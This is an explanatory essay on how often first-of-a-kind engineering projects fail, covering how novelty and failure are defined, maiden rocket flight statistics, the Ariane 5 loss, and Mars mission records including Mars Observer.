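# How often first-of-a-kind engineering fails, and whether superhuman designers would do better

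## What counts as a first attempt and as a failure

First-of-a-kind engineering is the building of things that have no full-scale precedent. Examples are the first launch of a new rocket design, a bridge with a longer span than any other, a nuclear reactor of a new type, and a chemical plant whose process has so far run only in a laboratory. The engineers usually know the relevant physics well, but they lack experience of the finished object working in the conditions they designed it for. How often does such an object work the first time, if a competent team builds it with enough time and money?

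Much of what we know about how often first-of-a-kind engineering fails comes from launch logs, accident inquiries and industrial surveys. Any guess at how much a superhuman designer would improve on that record has to start from the same sources. But the people who compiled them had different purposes and did not all mean the same thing by "new" or "failed".

### Three kinds of novelty

A project is first-of-a-kind if it is the first full-scale example of a design, or the first use of a known design outside the conditions in which it has worked. An untested regime is a range of size, speed, load or environment for which no full-scale experience exists. Engineers can learn a good deal about such a regime from a wind-tunnel model or a pilot plant (a small working version of the planned plant), but they still have to extrapolate from it to the full-scale design.

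A project can be the first of its kind because of its design, its environment or its scale. A rocket with an engine that has never flown has a new design. A parachute that works on Earth faces a new environment when it has to open in the thin air of Mars. A suspension bridge 50% longer than the longest one standing is new in scale, even if its design and surroundings are familiar.

A change of environment is easy to underrate because the machine itself has a track record. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), a procedure from a company that certifies offshore equipment, classes proven technology in a new environment as new technology. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, does the same for known products used in a new way. Ahluwalia's *Managing New Technology Risks* (2018) describes DNV GL's scoring grid, which runs from 1 (no new technical uncertainties) to 4 (demanding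 new technical challenges). Proven technology in a new application scores 3, the same as unproven technology in a familiar one. The equal scores are a certifier's judgement, not a measurement, but companies do act on it. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship*, an account of Norway's carbon capture programme, describes how the operator of a waste-to-energy plant in Oslo chose a capture process that already had a reference plant in Canada. Because Oslo had different flue gas and Norway had stricter emission limits, the operator built and ran its own pilot plant before accepting the process.

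Enlarging a design is a form of novelty because its properties grow at different rates. Doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section carrying that weight by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. The physics is the same, but an effect that was negligible in the small version can dominate in the large one. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study of 44 chemical plants for the research institute RAND, classes large scale-ups as "unproven technology", along with new equipment, new raw materials and new chemical steps. It adds that, very occasionally, a process fails in a plant that is standard except for a modest increase in size.

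Deciding what counts as new takes judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, has to make that judgement about rockets. Under its *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide for launch companies, a new type of propulsion or a meaningful change in the size of a stage can make a rocket's earlier flights irrelevant, or at least reduce their weight. Combining stages that have all flown before, but never together, can have the same effect. Altered joints and refined guidance software normally do not. The guide also lists a change of developer as significant. Similarly, *Novelty and Technical Complexity*, a paper on large construction projects, remarks that two identical plants can fare very differently if different contractors build them. It adds that plants that differ tenfold in size may be much alike and fare alike. Size is therefore only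 a rough sign of how unfamiliar a project is to its team.

### Four outcomes that go by the name of failure

The most obvious outcome is destruction, as when a rocket explodes or a bridge collapses. In a loss of mission, the hardware may survive but does not do its job, as when a probe reaches its planet but never transmits. A plant that runs for years at a fraction of its planned output is performing below specification. A project may also finish late or over budget but have no other faults.

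A failure rate means nothing unless its author defines failure. Someone who counts every overrun as a failure can report a far higher rate than someone who counts only wrecks, even from the same list of projects.

Definitions differ even within one field. The FAA counts failures for the sake of public safety, and it warns that these are not the same as failed missions. A satellite that reaches the right orbit but never switches on is a mission failure, though it endangers nobody on the ground. A rocket that delivers its satellite correctly but drops debris outside the planned area is a failure to the FAA, even though the customer got what it wanted. The agency also counts some flights as failures when nothing bad happened, if the same fault would probably have caused a failure with a heavier payload or on the way to a different orbit. It allows companies to score partial failures, and under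 a special exception for damage from testing, some losses count as neither failure nor success. That exception matters because some launch companies fly early to find faults and expect to lose vehicles.

Merrow and colleagues count a plant as working below specification if it does not make a product of acceptable quality in the quantities that its design assumed. They exclude plants that stood idle because nobody wanted the product or because raw material ran short. They also exclude cost increases that have nothing to do with the technology. If an estimator allows $5.5 million for a piece of equipment and inflation pushes the price to $7 million, they remove the extra $1.5 million. But if the owner has to buy a more expensive type because the original equipment cannot do its job, they keep the difference, because it measures what the designers did not know.

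Whether a project is over budget also depends on which estimate it is compared with. Estimators typically aim to come within 30 to 40 percent of the final cost at the research stage, and within about 5 percent when the design is nearly finished. An overrun against an early estimate is therefore weaker evidence of error than one of the same size against a late estimate. A project that overruns or performs badly may still have been worth building. Merrow and colleagues point out that an innovative plant may cost much more than its builders expected and still be cheaper than the technology it replaces, and that a plant that performs badly may pay for itself if the company's next plants of that type run well.

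### Choosing the cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone counts a failure rate. A first-of-a-kind project has no exact precedent, but it can still belong to a reference class. A rocket with a unique design, for example, is still one of many rockets that have had a maiden flight. The National Academies' *Readiness to Proceed for First-of-a-Kind Projects*, a chapter from a review of the US Department of Energy, states that no direct historical comparison is possible because such projects are unique, but it also recommends checking costs against analogous projects.

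The FAA likewise requires a launch company whose rocket has flown once or not at all to base its failure estimate on the flights of similar vehicles. Similarity covers the hardware (propellants, type of control system), how thoroughly the developer tests, and how much experience it has. The company may weight each past flight between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembles the new case.

The formula that the agency uses to compare groups of flights shows why it helps to look beyond the rocket's own record. After *r* failures and *s* successes, the unknown failure probability follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, with parameters *r* + 0.5 and *s* + 0.5. Its mean is (*r* + 0.5)/(*r* + *s* + 1). One successful flight gives an estimate of 25 percent and one failed flight gives 75 percent, but in both cases the curve is so broad that it rules out very little. The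 curve narrows with more flights. If the curves for two groups of rockets then barely overlap, the groups probably belong in separate reference classes, provided that there is also a reason to separate them. The agency gives flights 4, 8, 12 and 16 as an example of a group that no logic would justify setting apart.

No choice of class is perfect, because the more closely a class resembles the case in hand, the fewer members it has. Projects by "a competent team with enough time and money" are a narrow class, and hard to isolate. Merrow and colleagues could exclude the cost of strikes and bad weather, but they found no way to quantify poor management. The National Academies observe that senior managers often start building before technical questions are resolved, and develop the technology at the same time. A count of failed first attempts therefore reflects haste as well as technical difficulty.

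Two distortions affect all such counts. The first is that people remember famous failures and overlook quiet successes. A bridge that collapses gets an inquiry and a place in the textbooks, so it is easier to find than a successful bridge that was just as untested when it was built. Anyone who gathers cases from memory or from books on disasters will therefore get a failure rate that is too high, and adding more cases from the same sources will not correct it. The remedy is to list the attempts before looking at how they ended, for instance by taking every maiden flight in a given period. Merrow and colleagues could not quite do this because the data belonged to private companies, but they told the companies not to pick a plant solely because of problems with its cost or performance. Some selection remained, since the companies made the final choice of plants and several declined to take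 part because their archives were poor or the data too sensitive. The researchers also had to drop 14 of the 58 plants for which they received data, because too much was missing.

The other distortion is that abandoned projects never enter the count. In an earlier phase of the RAND work, researchers looked at ten energy plant projects, of which companies had built only four. A survey of operating plants would miss the other six. It would also miss Norway's cancelled capture project at Mongstad. Its planners flagged possibly carcinogenic emissions as a potential showstopper, and the research that followed helped later projects, according to CCS Norway, but nobody built the full-scale plant, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. If teams tend to drop the designs that would have failed, the failure rate among finished projects understates how often ambitious plans fail. If they drop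 projects for lack of money or customers, the omission may hardly affect the rate. Outsiders often can't tell why a team dropped a project.

### Reliability growth, risk assessment and margin

The main reason to treat first attempts separately is reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as engineers correct the defects that early failures and near-failures expose. The FAA says first flights have a poorer record because errors in design, manufacture and procedure are more likely to show up then.

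Reliability growth takes more than repetition. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned over thirty years of Space Shuttle flights to calculate how dangerous the vehicle had been at earlier dates. The calculated risk of losing crew and vehicle fell in steps, barely improving over the first 25 flights and dropping markedly only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia, which revealed the main sources of danger. It could also rise when the programme gave up safety margin for performance. These results come from a model rather than a count of accidents, but the pattern makes sense because engineers cannot correct a defect they have not noticed, however many flights go well. A team with only one attempt can get reliability growth only from tests.

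Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to fail without waiting for failures. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* reduces it to a few questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst splits the system into parts, estimates a failure probability for each and combines them. If a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the machine fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If a machine has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand, as long as nothing can disable both at once. NASA finds the method most useful for rare and severe accidents in complex systems, including accidents caused by a chain of events that each seem minor.

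The method's weakness is that its list of things that can go wrong may be incomplete. An unmodelled phenomenon, a physical effect that matters to the outcome but is missing from the designers' calculations, adds nothing to the sum. According to slides on the method published by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, analysts must work hard to make the list complete, but the result is better than nothing. The FAA accepts such an estimate from a launch company only if it agrees with the flight history of the rocket or of similar ones. The agency adds that developers often aim for a particular reliability, but the real figure is typically far lower until a system is very mature.

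Margin is strength, capacity or time beyond what the calculation requires. A beam that has to carry ten tonnes and could carry twenty has ten tonnes of margin. If the real load turns out to be thirteen, the beam holds, even if nobody foresaw why the load would be higher. Risk assessment, by contrast, helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of. In budgets and schedules, margin is called contingency, and the National Academies report that first-of-a-kind projects have sometimes received only as much of it as a conventional project would need. Margin adds weight or expense, or reduces performance, so there is always a reason to trim it. Each kind of margin also protects only against certain errors. For example, a bridge deck with twice the strength it needs to carry its traffic may still be too flexible in a wind.

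## First flights of new rockets

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It climbed normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded about 4 kilometres above its launch site in French Guiana. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), which the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board completed within seven weeks, traces the loss to guidance software that had flown without trouble on the previous model, Ariane 4.

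### The loss of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 depended on an inertial reference system, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The box calculated the rocket's orientation and movement, and the main computer used the results to swivel the engine nozzles and keep the rocket on course. The rocket carried two of these boxes with identical hardware and software, one in use and one running as a backup. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

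One routine in the software was useful only on the ground, where it aligned the box by finding the vertical and true north. The box switched to flight mode just before launch, but on earlier Arianes the engineers had kept the routine running for another 50 seconds, which in a normal launch was some 40 seconds into the flight. The extra time let them resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the team kept it, presumably because they did not want to alter software that worked.

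The routine calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which rose with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software stored this number in a 64-bit format and then copied it into a 16-bit slot, whose maximum value is 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely below that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

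The backup box failed first. Its computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later the active box, which was running the same code and measuring the same motion, shut down too, so the main computer had no working backup to switch to. The active box was now sending a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the core, which correctly triggered the self-destruct system.

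The programmers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow in such a conversion. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. They were wrong about the horizontal bias. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the box, so the supplier never tested the box against it.

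The engineers had another chance to catch the fault when they simulated complete flights on the ground. They had planned to include the real boxes, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the boxes had already passed their own tests, and that the simulator could not feed them signals precise enough to check the navigation. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to treat the boxes as proven just because they had passed separate tests or flown on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

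The backup was useless because the designers had planned for random hardware faults. If a component wears out or breaks in one box, the other will probably still work, but a design error is present in both.

The team was not careless. The Board praised the quality of the engineering in general, and *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, mentions thousands of corrections made during earlier tests and reviews. The flight also produced surprises unrelated to the software. For example, 22 seconds after ignition, the hydraulic pressure in the system that steers the main engine began to oscillate about ten times a second, and nobody had fully explained this when the Board reported.

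### How often maiden flights fail

Worldwide from 1980 to 2002, developers who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73 percent), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28 percent), according to the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The FAA called a developer experienced if it had produced at least one rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33 percent or less. The FAA counted a flight once the rocket moved off its launch platform.

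These samples are small. The 95 percent intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, run from 43 to 90 percent for the newcomers and from 12 to 51 percent for the experienced developers. The intervals overlap slightly, but if experience made no difference, a difference this large between the two groups would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100.

*First flight facts*, a 2006 article in The Space Review, covers nearly the same period and reports 14 mission failures in 29 first flights, or 48 percent. Newcomers again failed 73 percent of the time, and experienced companies 33 percent. The FAA's two groups also add up to 29, so these are probably the same flights, with one more failure among the experienced companies (6 of 18 instead of 5). The counts probably differ because the article, unlike the FAA, includes every mission failure, even a working satellite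 left in a poor orbit. By comparison, about 6 percent of the roughly 2,500 launches since 1980 were mission failures.

It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to experience itself. Newcomers tend to have less money, and many of them build small rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts the reliability of US national security launches, finds that medium-sized rockets have done better than small or heavy ones. Of the 11 small rockets in its data, seven succeeded on their first flight. New engines seem to matter too. In an example in its draft guide, the FAA divides the first two flights of new rockets by new operators into three groups, based on whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. In the worst group, 10 of 14 flights failed, compared with 9 of 53 in the other two groups combined. The 2005 definitions are also somewhat circular.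 Developers leave the inexperienced group only by succeeding, so the experienced group contains those who have already shown that they can build a working rocket.

NASA's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports a much lower failure rate of 10 percent (15 failures in 151 flights), with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 16 percent. It covers the first two flights of American rockets from 1980 to 2017, and includes only developers that already had at least five successful launches. It also counts an existing model as new if it had a significant change, such as a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters.

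That last choice probably accounts for much of the difference. Their list includes nine versions of the Atlas V and nine of the Delta IV. The FAA's 2005 guide would allow an analyst to treat several of these as repeated flights of one rocket, because they share a core stage. Pooling first and second flights is unlikely to explain the lower rate, since in the Space Review's figures the experienced companies did slightly worse on their second flights (38 percent) than on their first. Rivalry between institutions doesn't explain it either, since Cross and Vesely began their work partly for the same group of government launch-safety specialists that helped produce the 2005 guide.

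Three other lists count the first flights of new rockets or rocket families, regardless of the developer's experience. Day's *Our rockets always blow up* (2006) covers the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families since Sputnik and counts 21 failures, 2 partial successes and 25 successes, including the Saturn V Moon rocket. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013), which draws on a commercial launch database, lists 22 brand-new rockets since 1990, of which 11 failed on their first flight. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* uses the same database, which is now part of Slingshot, and counts 18 failures in 40 first flights from 2010 to March 2025.

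| Source | Flights counted | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | New rockets by developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43–90% |
| Seradata | First flights of brand-new rockets, 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 | 50% | 31–69% |
| The Space Review | First flights of rockets not directly derived from another, 1980–2002 | 14 of 29 | 48% | 31–66% |
| Slingshot | First flights of new rockets, 2010–March 2025 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
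| Day | First flights of rocket families, 1957–2006 (partial successes not counted as failures) | 21 of 48 | 44% | 31–58% |
| FAA | New rockets by experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% | 12–51% |
| Cross and Vesely | First two flights of new or modified US rockets by experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | 6–16% |

The failure rate for new rockets therefore ranges from 10 to 73 percent, depending on the reference class. For a competent team with a truly new design, the closest match is the FAA's group of experienced developers. Its 28 percent rate comes from only 18 flights, and the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice that. The 10 percent figure fits a company putting a different upper stage on a rocket it already flies.

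First-flight failure rates across all builders hardly differ between periods. The Space Review article argues that the earliest launches should not count, because "essentially no one knew how to build a successful space booster" then. Yet Day's list, which includes them, has a slightly lower failure rate than the lists that start later. The lists overlap and define new rockets differently, so this is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. But half a century of accumulated knowledge has not made first-flight failures rare, perhaps because new companies and countries keep starting without much of it.

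In 2013 Seradata thought first flights had become more reliable, because only 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets flown since 2000 had failed on their first flight. But with only ten flights, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 11 to 60 percent, which includes the old rate of 50 percent.

### Estimating the risk of a rocket that has never flown

New rockets had failed far more often than probabilistic risk assessments suggested, so Cross and Vesely wanted a better way to predict first flights. They explain that these assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after many of its faults have been found and fixed. A new rocket still has design errors, quality-control lapses and installation mistakes. Its builders have also had few chances to test the whole system, so one underlying mistake may affect several parts. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its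 first flight as it is once mature.

For their alternative, they assigned each of the 15 failures in their data to a type of component or event, such as a first-stage engine or the separation of the fairing (the shell that protects the satellite). They calculated a failure probability for each type by dividing its failures by the number of times it had appeared on a first or second flight. They then applied these probabilities to a hypothetical two-stage rocket with three liquid engines and two solid motors on the first stage and two engines on the upper stage.

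| Component or event | Failures per number flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 1 | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid motors | 1 of 161 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 of 148 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Stage separation | 3 of 220 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Fairing separation | 3 of 149 | 1 | 2.0% |
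| Steering of the nozzles | 1 of 512 | 7 | 1.4% |

If every item has to work, the rocket's chance of success is the product of the items' chances of working. Here the product is 0.866, so the probability of failure is 0.134, or about 1 in 7. Adding up the last column would give a slightly higher figure, because it would count flights with two faults twice. This probability of failure is higher than the overall average of 10 percent because the hypothetical rocket has more engines than most. Each row is based on at most three failures, so the ranking of the components is very uncertain.

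Cross and Vesely then estimated how the risk falls with successive successful flights. The failure probability drops from 0.134 to 0.070 after one success, 0.024 after five, and 0.013, or 1 in 75, after ten. These figures show how far a run of successes should lower an analyst's estimate of the risk, not that every new rocket becomes ten times safer by its eleventh launch. The formula 0.146 / (1.09 + *n*), where *n* is the number of successful flights, reproduces them almost exactly. The original estimate carries about as much weight as a single flight, so one success nearly halves it.

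The FAA's 2005 guide has a more cautious table for rockets that have flown at least twice, which doesn't use the record of other rockets. For a rocket with eight successes in eight flights, the table gives a 0.09 risk of failure on the ninth, with a range from 0 to 0.18, compared with Cross and Vesely's 0.016. If two of the eight flights had failed, the FAA's estimate would be 0.28.

Cross and Vesely also let an analyst credit a component for experience gained before the new rocket flies. In their example, the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and part of the steering equipment have a good record on other rockets, so each gets credit for five flights. That lowers the risk of the first launch from 0.134 to about 0.09. To combine this estimate with an ordinary risk assessment, they use the formula *p* = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f**p*ₑ, where *p*₀ is the risk for a mature rocket, *p*ₑ is the risk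 for a new one, and *f* runs from 1 (no credit) to 0 (fully mature). If the mature risk is 0.01, the early risk is 0.134 and *f* is one half, the combined estimate is 0.072.

The loss of Ariane 5 shows how such credit can mislead. The inertial reference system had a good record on Ariane 4, so an analyst might well have given it credit for several flights. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the system failed. Cross and Vesely give no credit for avionics in their example because they assume that a new rocket will have its own software. They also warn that rockets with new technology may fail in new ways, which a table of past failures cannot include.

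### Rockets that first flew after 2010

In Slingshot's figures, the failure rate falls from 45 percent on the first flight to 27 percent on the second (7 of 26) and 6 percent on the third (1 of 18). Two of 13 fourth flights failed, and none of 12 fifth flights did. This fall may partly reflect which rockets kept flying, rather than growing reliability, because only some of those that made a first flight reached a fifth. Some were too recent to have flown again, and companies had abandoned others. Relativity Space, for example, raised more than $1.3 billion, spent seven or eight years developing its Terran 1 rocket and cancelled it after a single unsuccessful flight in 2023 (Kulu, 2025, *Small Launchers 2025*).

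The 12 rockets with five flights each allow a fairer comparison. Four of them failed on their first flight, one on the second, none on the third, two on the fourth and none on the fifth. Their risk seems to have fallen after the first flight, though less smoothly than in the full table. They also did better than the other rockets on the first flight, with 4 failures in 12 compared with 14 in 28. Even this comparison makes new rockets look more reliable than they are, because a company whose rocket keeps failing may never reach a fifth launch.

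Growth in reliability is harder to see across a whole national fleet. In *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017) examined 795 American launches from 1980 to 2015 and found rocket problems in 52 of them. These included some missions that reached the intended orbit but in which the rocket underperformed or damaged the satellite. Failures due to design and to manufacturing or other processes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the period. The researchers think this is probably because manufacturers kept changing their rockets, so later flights did not repeat earlier ones.

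The most recent maiden flights in Slingshot's table, from January 2023 to March 2025, include eight failures and six successes. The successes included two large American rockets, Vulcan Centaur and New Glenn, and China's Long March 12. The failures included Japan's H3 and the American Terran 1, and Seradata attributes both losses to the second stage. Slingshot also lists the first flight of Ariane 6 as a failure, although the rocket put 9 of its 11 payloads into the correct orbits, according to Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025). An auxiliary propulsion unit failed, which prevented the upper-stage engine from firing a third time. The Japanese rocket KAIROS flew for only five seconds before its safety system, whose limits were too strict, destroyed it over a minor deviation.

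In 2024, maiden flights failed far more often than other launches. Slingshot counts 8 failures in 259 orbital launch attempts that year. Five of those launches were maiden flights listed in its table of new rockets, and two of them failed. Of the other 254, six failed, or about 2 percent.

The table ends with the March 2025 first flight of Spectrum, a small rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace. The rocket fell into the sea after about 30 seconds. The Australian rocket Eris also failed on its first flight that July, according to Seradata's *Reliability Info*. A failure rate up to late 2026 would need a complete list of later first flights, not just the ones that made the news.

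The later results for rockets already in the table are clearer. Spectrum reached orbit on its second flight, on 5 September 2026, and released five small satellites, according to Space Daily's *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades* (2026). Vulcan Centaur failed on its fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, and lost a cargo of Amazon satellites. Its owner, United Launch Alliance (ULA), had two decades of experience and, by its own account, a perfect record until then. *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* (Wall, 2026) reports early signs that the booster had underperformed from just after lift-off.

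For a rocket with four successful flights, Cross and Vesely's method puts the risk of failure on the fifth at 0.029, while the FAA's table puts it at 0.17. One failure cannot show which estimate is closer. An analyst who recorded only successes and failures would also have missed warnings about this rocket. Roulette (2026), in *Rocket from Boeing-Lockheed firm fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites*, reports that the solid boosters had given trouble on the two flights before the failure, although both delivered their satellites. The Pentagon had not yet cleared the rocket to carry Pentagon satellites again.

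In May 2026, a New Glenn rocket exploded on the pad during an engine test, within days of its planned flight (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026). Under the FAA's 2005 definition, the explosion does not belong in the flight record because the rocket never lifted off.

### Developers who expect to lose rockets

Some developers launch before they have removed every fault they could find on the ground, treating the flight as a test and expecting to learn from failures. The FAA calls this approach "fail fast, fail forward". According to its draft guide, rockets developed this way generally fail more often on their early flights than rockets whose developers try to fix weaknesses before launch.

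SpaceX has developed Starship, the largest rocket ever built, through repeated test flights. On the first full-scale test flight in 2023, several engines failed to ignite and the rocket tumbled until its self-destruct system destroyed it, according to WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion*. The seventh and eighth flights ended in explosions, and another Starship blew up on the ground before the tenth. The fourteenth flight, in September 2026, was the first to reach orbit. According to Live Science's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time*, it was also SpaceX's first attempt to put Starship into orbit, because all the earlier flights were suborbital.

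Starship's development programme can appear as a string of failures, as one success or not at all, depending on which flights are counted. Its first flight failed, but its first attempt to reach orbit succeeded, although it lost an engine and came back early. Slingshot left the four Starship flights of 2024 out of its annual figures because they were suborbital.

A failed maiden flight is weaker evidence of how well engineers can predict a new design's behaviour if the developer chose to launch early. The failure may be due to a fault that a few more months of ground tests would have revealed, but the developer decided that losing a rocket was cheaper than doing those tests. Its failure rate therefore depends partly on the price of a rocket and the cost of delay. If a team has instead tested everything it reasonably can, a failure shows what it was unable to foresee or failed to check. Including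 many early launches in the overall failure rate will overstate how often these careful teams fail.

Leaving out every flight that its developer calls a test would make the failure rate too low, because companies have an interest in describing failures as successful tests. After Spectrum fell into the sea, Isar's chief executive said that the flight had "met all our expectations" and was "a great success". Choices made before launch are better evidence of whether a flight was a test. The FAA's draft guide suggests looking at the value of the payload, among other things, as a sign of how thoroughly a developer has worked. Terran 1 carried no satellite on its only flight, and Spectrum's first flight carried instruments in place of a customer's satellite, so both companies had at least prepared for a loss. Vulcan's fifth flight carried Amazon satellites, so it was plainly meant to succeed.

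Flying early makes sense only for a developer that can afford to lose rockets. SpaceX learned to land and reuse its Falcon 9 boosters by improving them over many flights. The Space Review reports that Blue Origin needed New Glenn's landing and reuse to work from the start because the booster is so large and expensive. Smaller companies may run out of money before they learn enough. Astra, whose Rocket 3 failed on its first two flights, was worth about $2.1 billion when it went public in 2021. Its owners took it private three years later for about $10 million.

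## Probes lost at Mars and the Moon

SpaceX could lose one Starship and launch another a few months later. A Mars team usually has one spacecraft, sometimes two, and if it misses its launch window, it waits about 26 months for the planets to line up again. The team builds much of the probe specially for the mission. After launch, engineers can't replace parts, so they can repair the probe only by sending new commands or software.

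Engineers also cannot rehearse the whole mission. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent of Earth's, and the air pressure at the surface is less than 1 percent of Earth's. They can open a parachute in the thin air high above Earth and fire a landing engine on a test stand, but no facility combines the speed, air and gravity of a real arrival. Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe of 1999, had to slow from 6.9 kilometres per second to a soft touchdown in about five and a half minutes. A radio signal from Mars can take more than 20 minutes to reach Earth, so the lander's computer had to control the landing without help. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages most of NASA's Mars missions, found that most of the gaps in testing concerned the parachute, the powered descent and the touchdown, which are the hardest phases to test as a whole.

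### The record at Mars

Space agencies launched 47 missions to Mars from 1960 to 2020. In the table below, a mission worked if its main spacecraft did its main job. It partly worked if an orbiter succeeded but its lander did not, or if the spacecraft reached Mars and failed early. The table leaves out probes that only passed Mars on the way to somewhere else.

| Launched | Missions | Worked | Partly worked | Failed | Failures at launch or in Earth orbit |
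|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 1970s | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980s | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1990s | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2000s | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 20 | 6 | 21 | 11 |

The overall failure rate is 45 percent, but about half of the failures happened before the probe had properly set off, mostly because of the rocket. Of the 36 missions that got past that stage, 10 failed (28 percent). The failure rate has also fallen over time, from 20 of the 32 missions launched before 2000 to 1 of the 15 launched from 2000 to 2020.

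Of the 18 Mars missions launched by agencies that had not yet had a working spacecraft there, 11 failed (61 percent). Of the 29 launched by agencies that had, even if it had only partly worked, 10 failed (34 percent). Within the second group, NASA failed in 4 of 20 missions after its first success in 1965, while the Soviet Union and later Russia failed in 6 of 8 after their first partial successes in 1971.

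Seven agencies have sent their own missions to Mars. The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan failed at their first attempts. Europe's first orbiter worked, but its British-built lander, Beagle 2, never made contact. India, the United Arab Emirates and China all succeeded at their first attempts, between 2013 and 2021. By then, India and China had already sent spacecraft to the Moon, and the Emirates built their orbiter with American universities, so these teams were more experienced than a count of first attempts suggests.

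NASA's Mars landings have succeeded more often than its Mars missions as a whole. Nine of its ten large landers touched down safely. These include its first lander, Viking 1, as well as Curiosity, which used an entirely new landing method in 2012. NASA's losses are still the most useful to study, because its inquiries published what the engineers had known and which tests they had skipped.

### Mars Observer

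Mars Observer left Earth on 25 September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, its computer began to pressurize the fuel tanks. The transmitter was off during this step, as the flight rules required, and controllers never heard from the spacecraft again.

NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) had no data from the moment of failure. The investigators drew up about 60 scenarios and discarded those that could not explain why the spacecraft went silent when it did and stayed silent. They also ruled out random breakdowns, because one was unlikely to happen in the few minutes during which the spacecraft failed. The most probable remaining explanation was a leak in the propulsion system.

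The engines burned a fuel, monomethyl hydrazine, with an oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide, and the two ignite on contact. One-way check valves were supposed to keep the oxidizer out of the pressurization tubing, but the board thought some oxidizer had seeped past them during the eleven-month flight. When the tanks were pressurized, the gas would have pushed it into the fuel, and the reaction would have burst the tubing. The escaping propellant would then have set the spacecraft spinning. Malin Space Science Systems, which built the spacecraft's camera, wrote in *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) that a fast spin would have switched the computer to an emergency mode that interrupted its stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

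Mars Observer was a modified commercial Earth satellite, and its valves came from that kind of mission, in which the tanks are pressurized soon after launch. The American Institute of Physics reports that the team originally planned to pressurize Mars Observer's tanks after five days. In February 1992, managers postponed this until the approach to Mars because other spacecraft had had trouble after early pressurization. The delay left the valves holding back oxidizer in the cold for eleven months instead of the planned five days.

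A test on Earth that held oxidizer against the valves at the right temperature would probably have revealed the danger of the leak. After the loss, JPL measured how fast oxidizer passed through such valves, and two military laboratories studied what happened when it met the fuel. Managers changed the plan only seven months before launch, which was too late to complete a full-length test before the launch but early enough to complete one months before the spacecraft reached Mars. Controllers might then have pressurized the tanks earlier.

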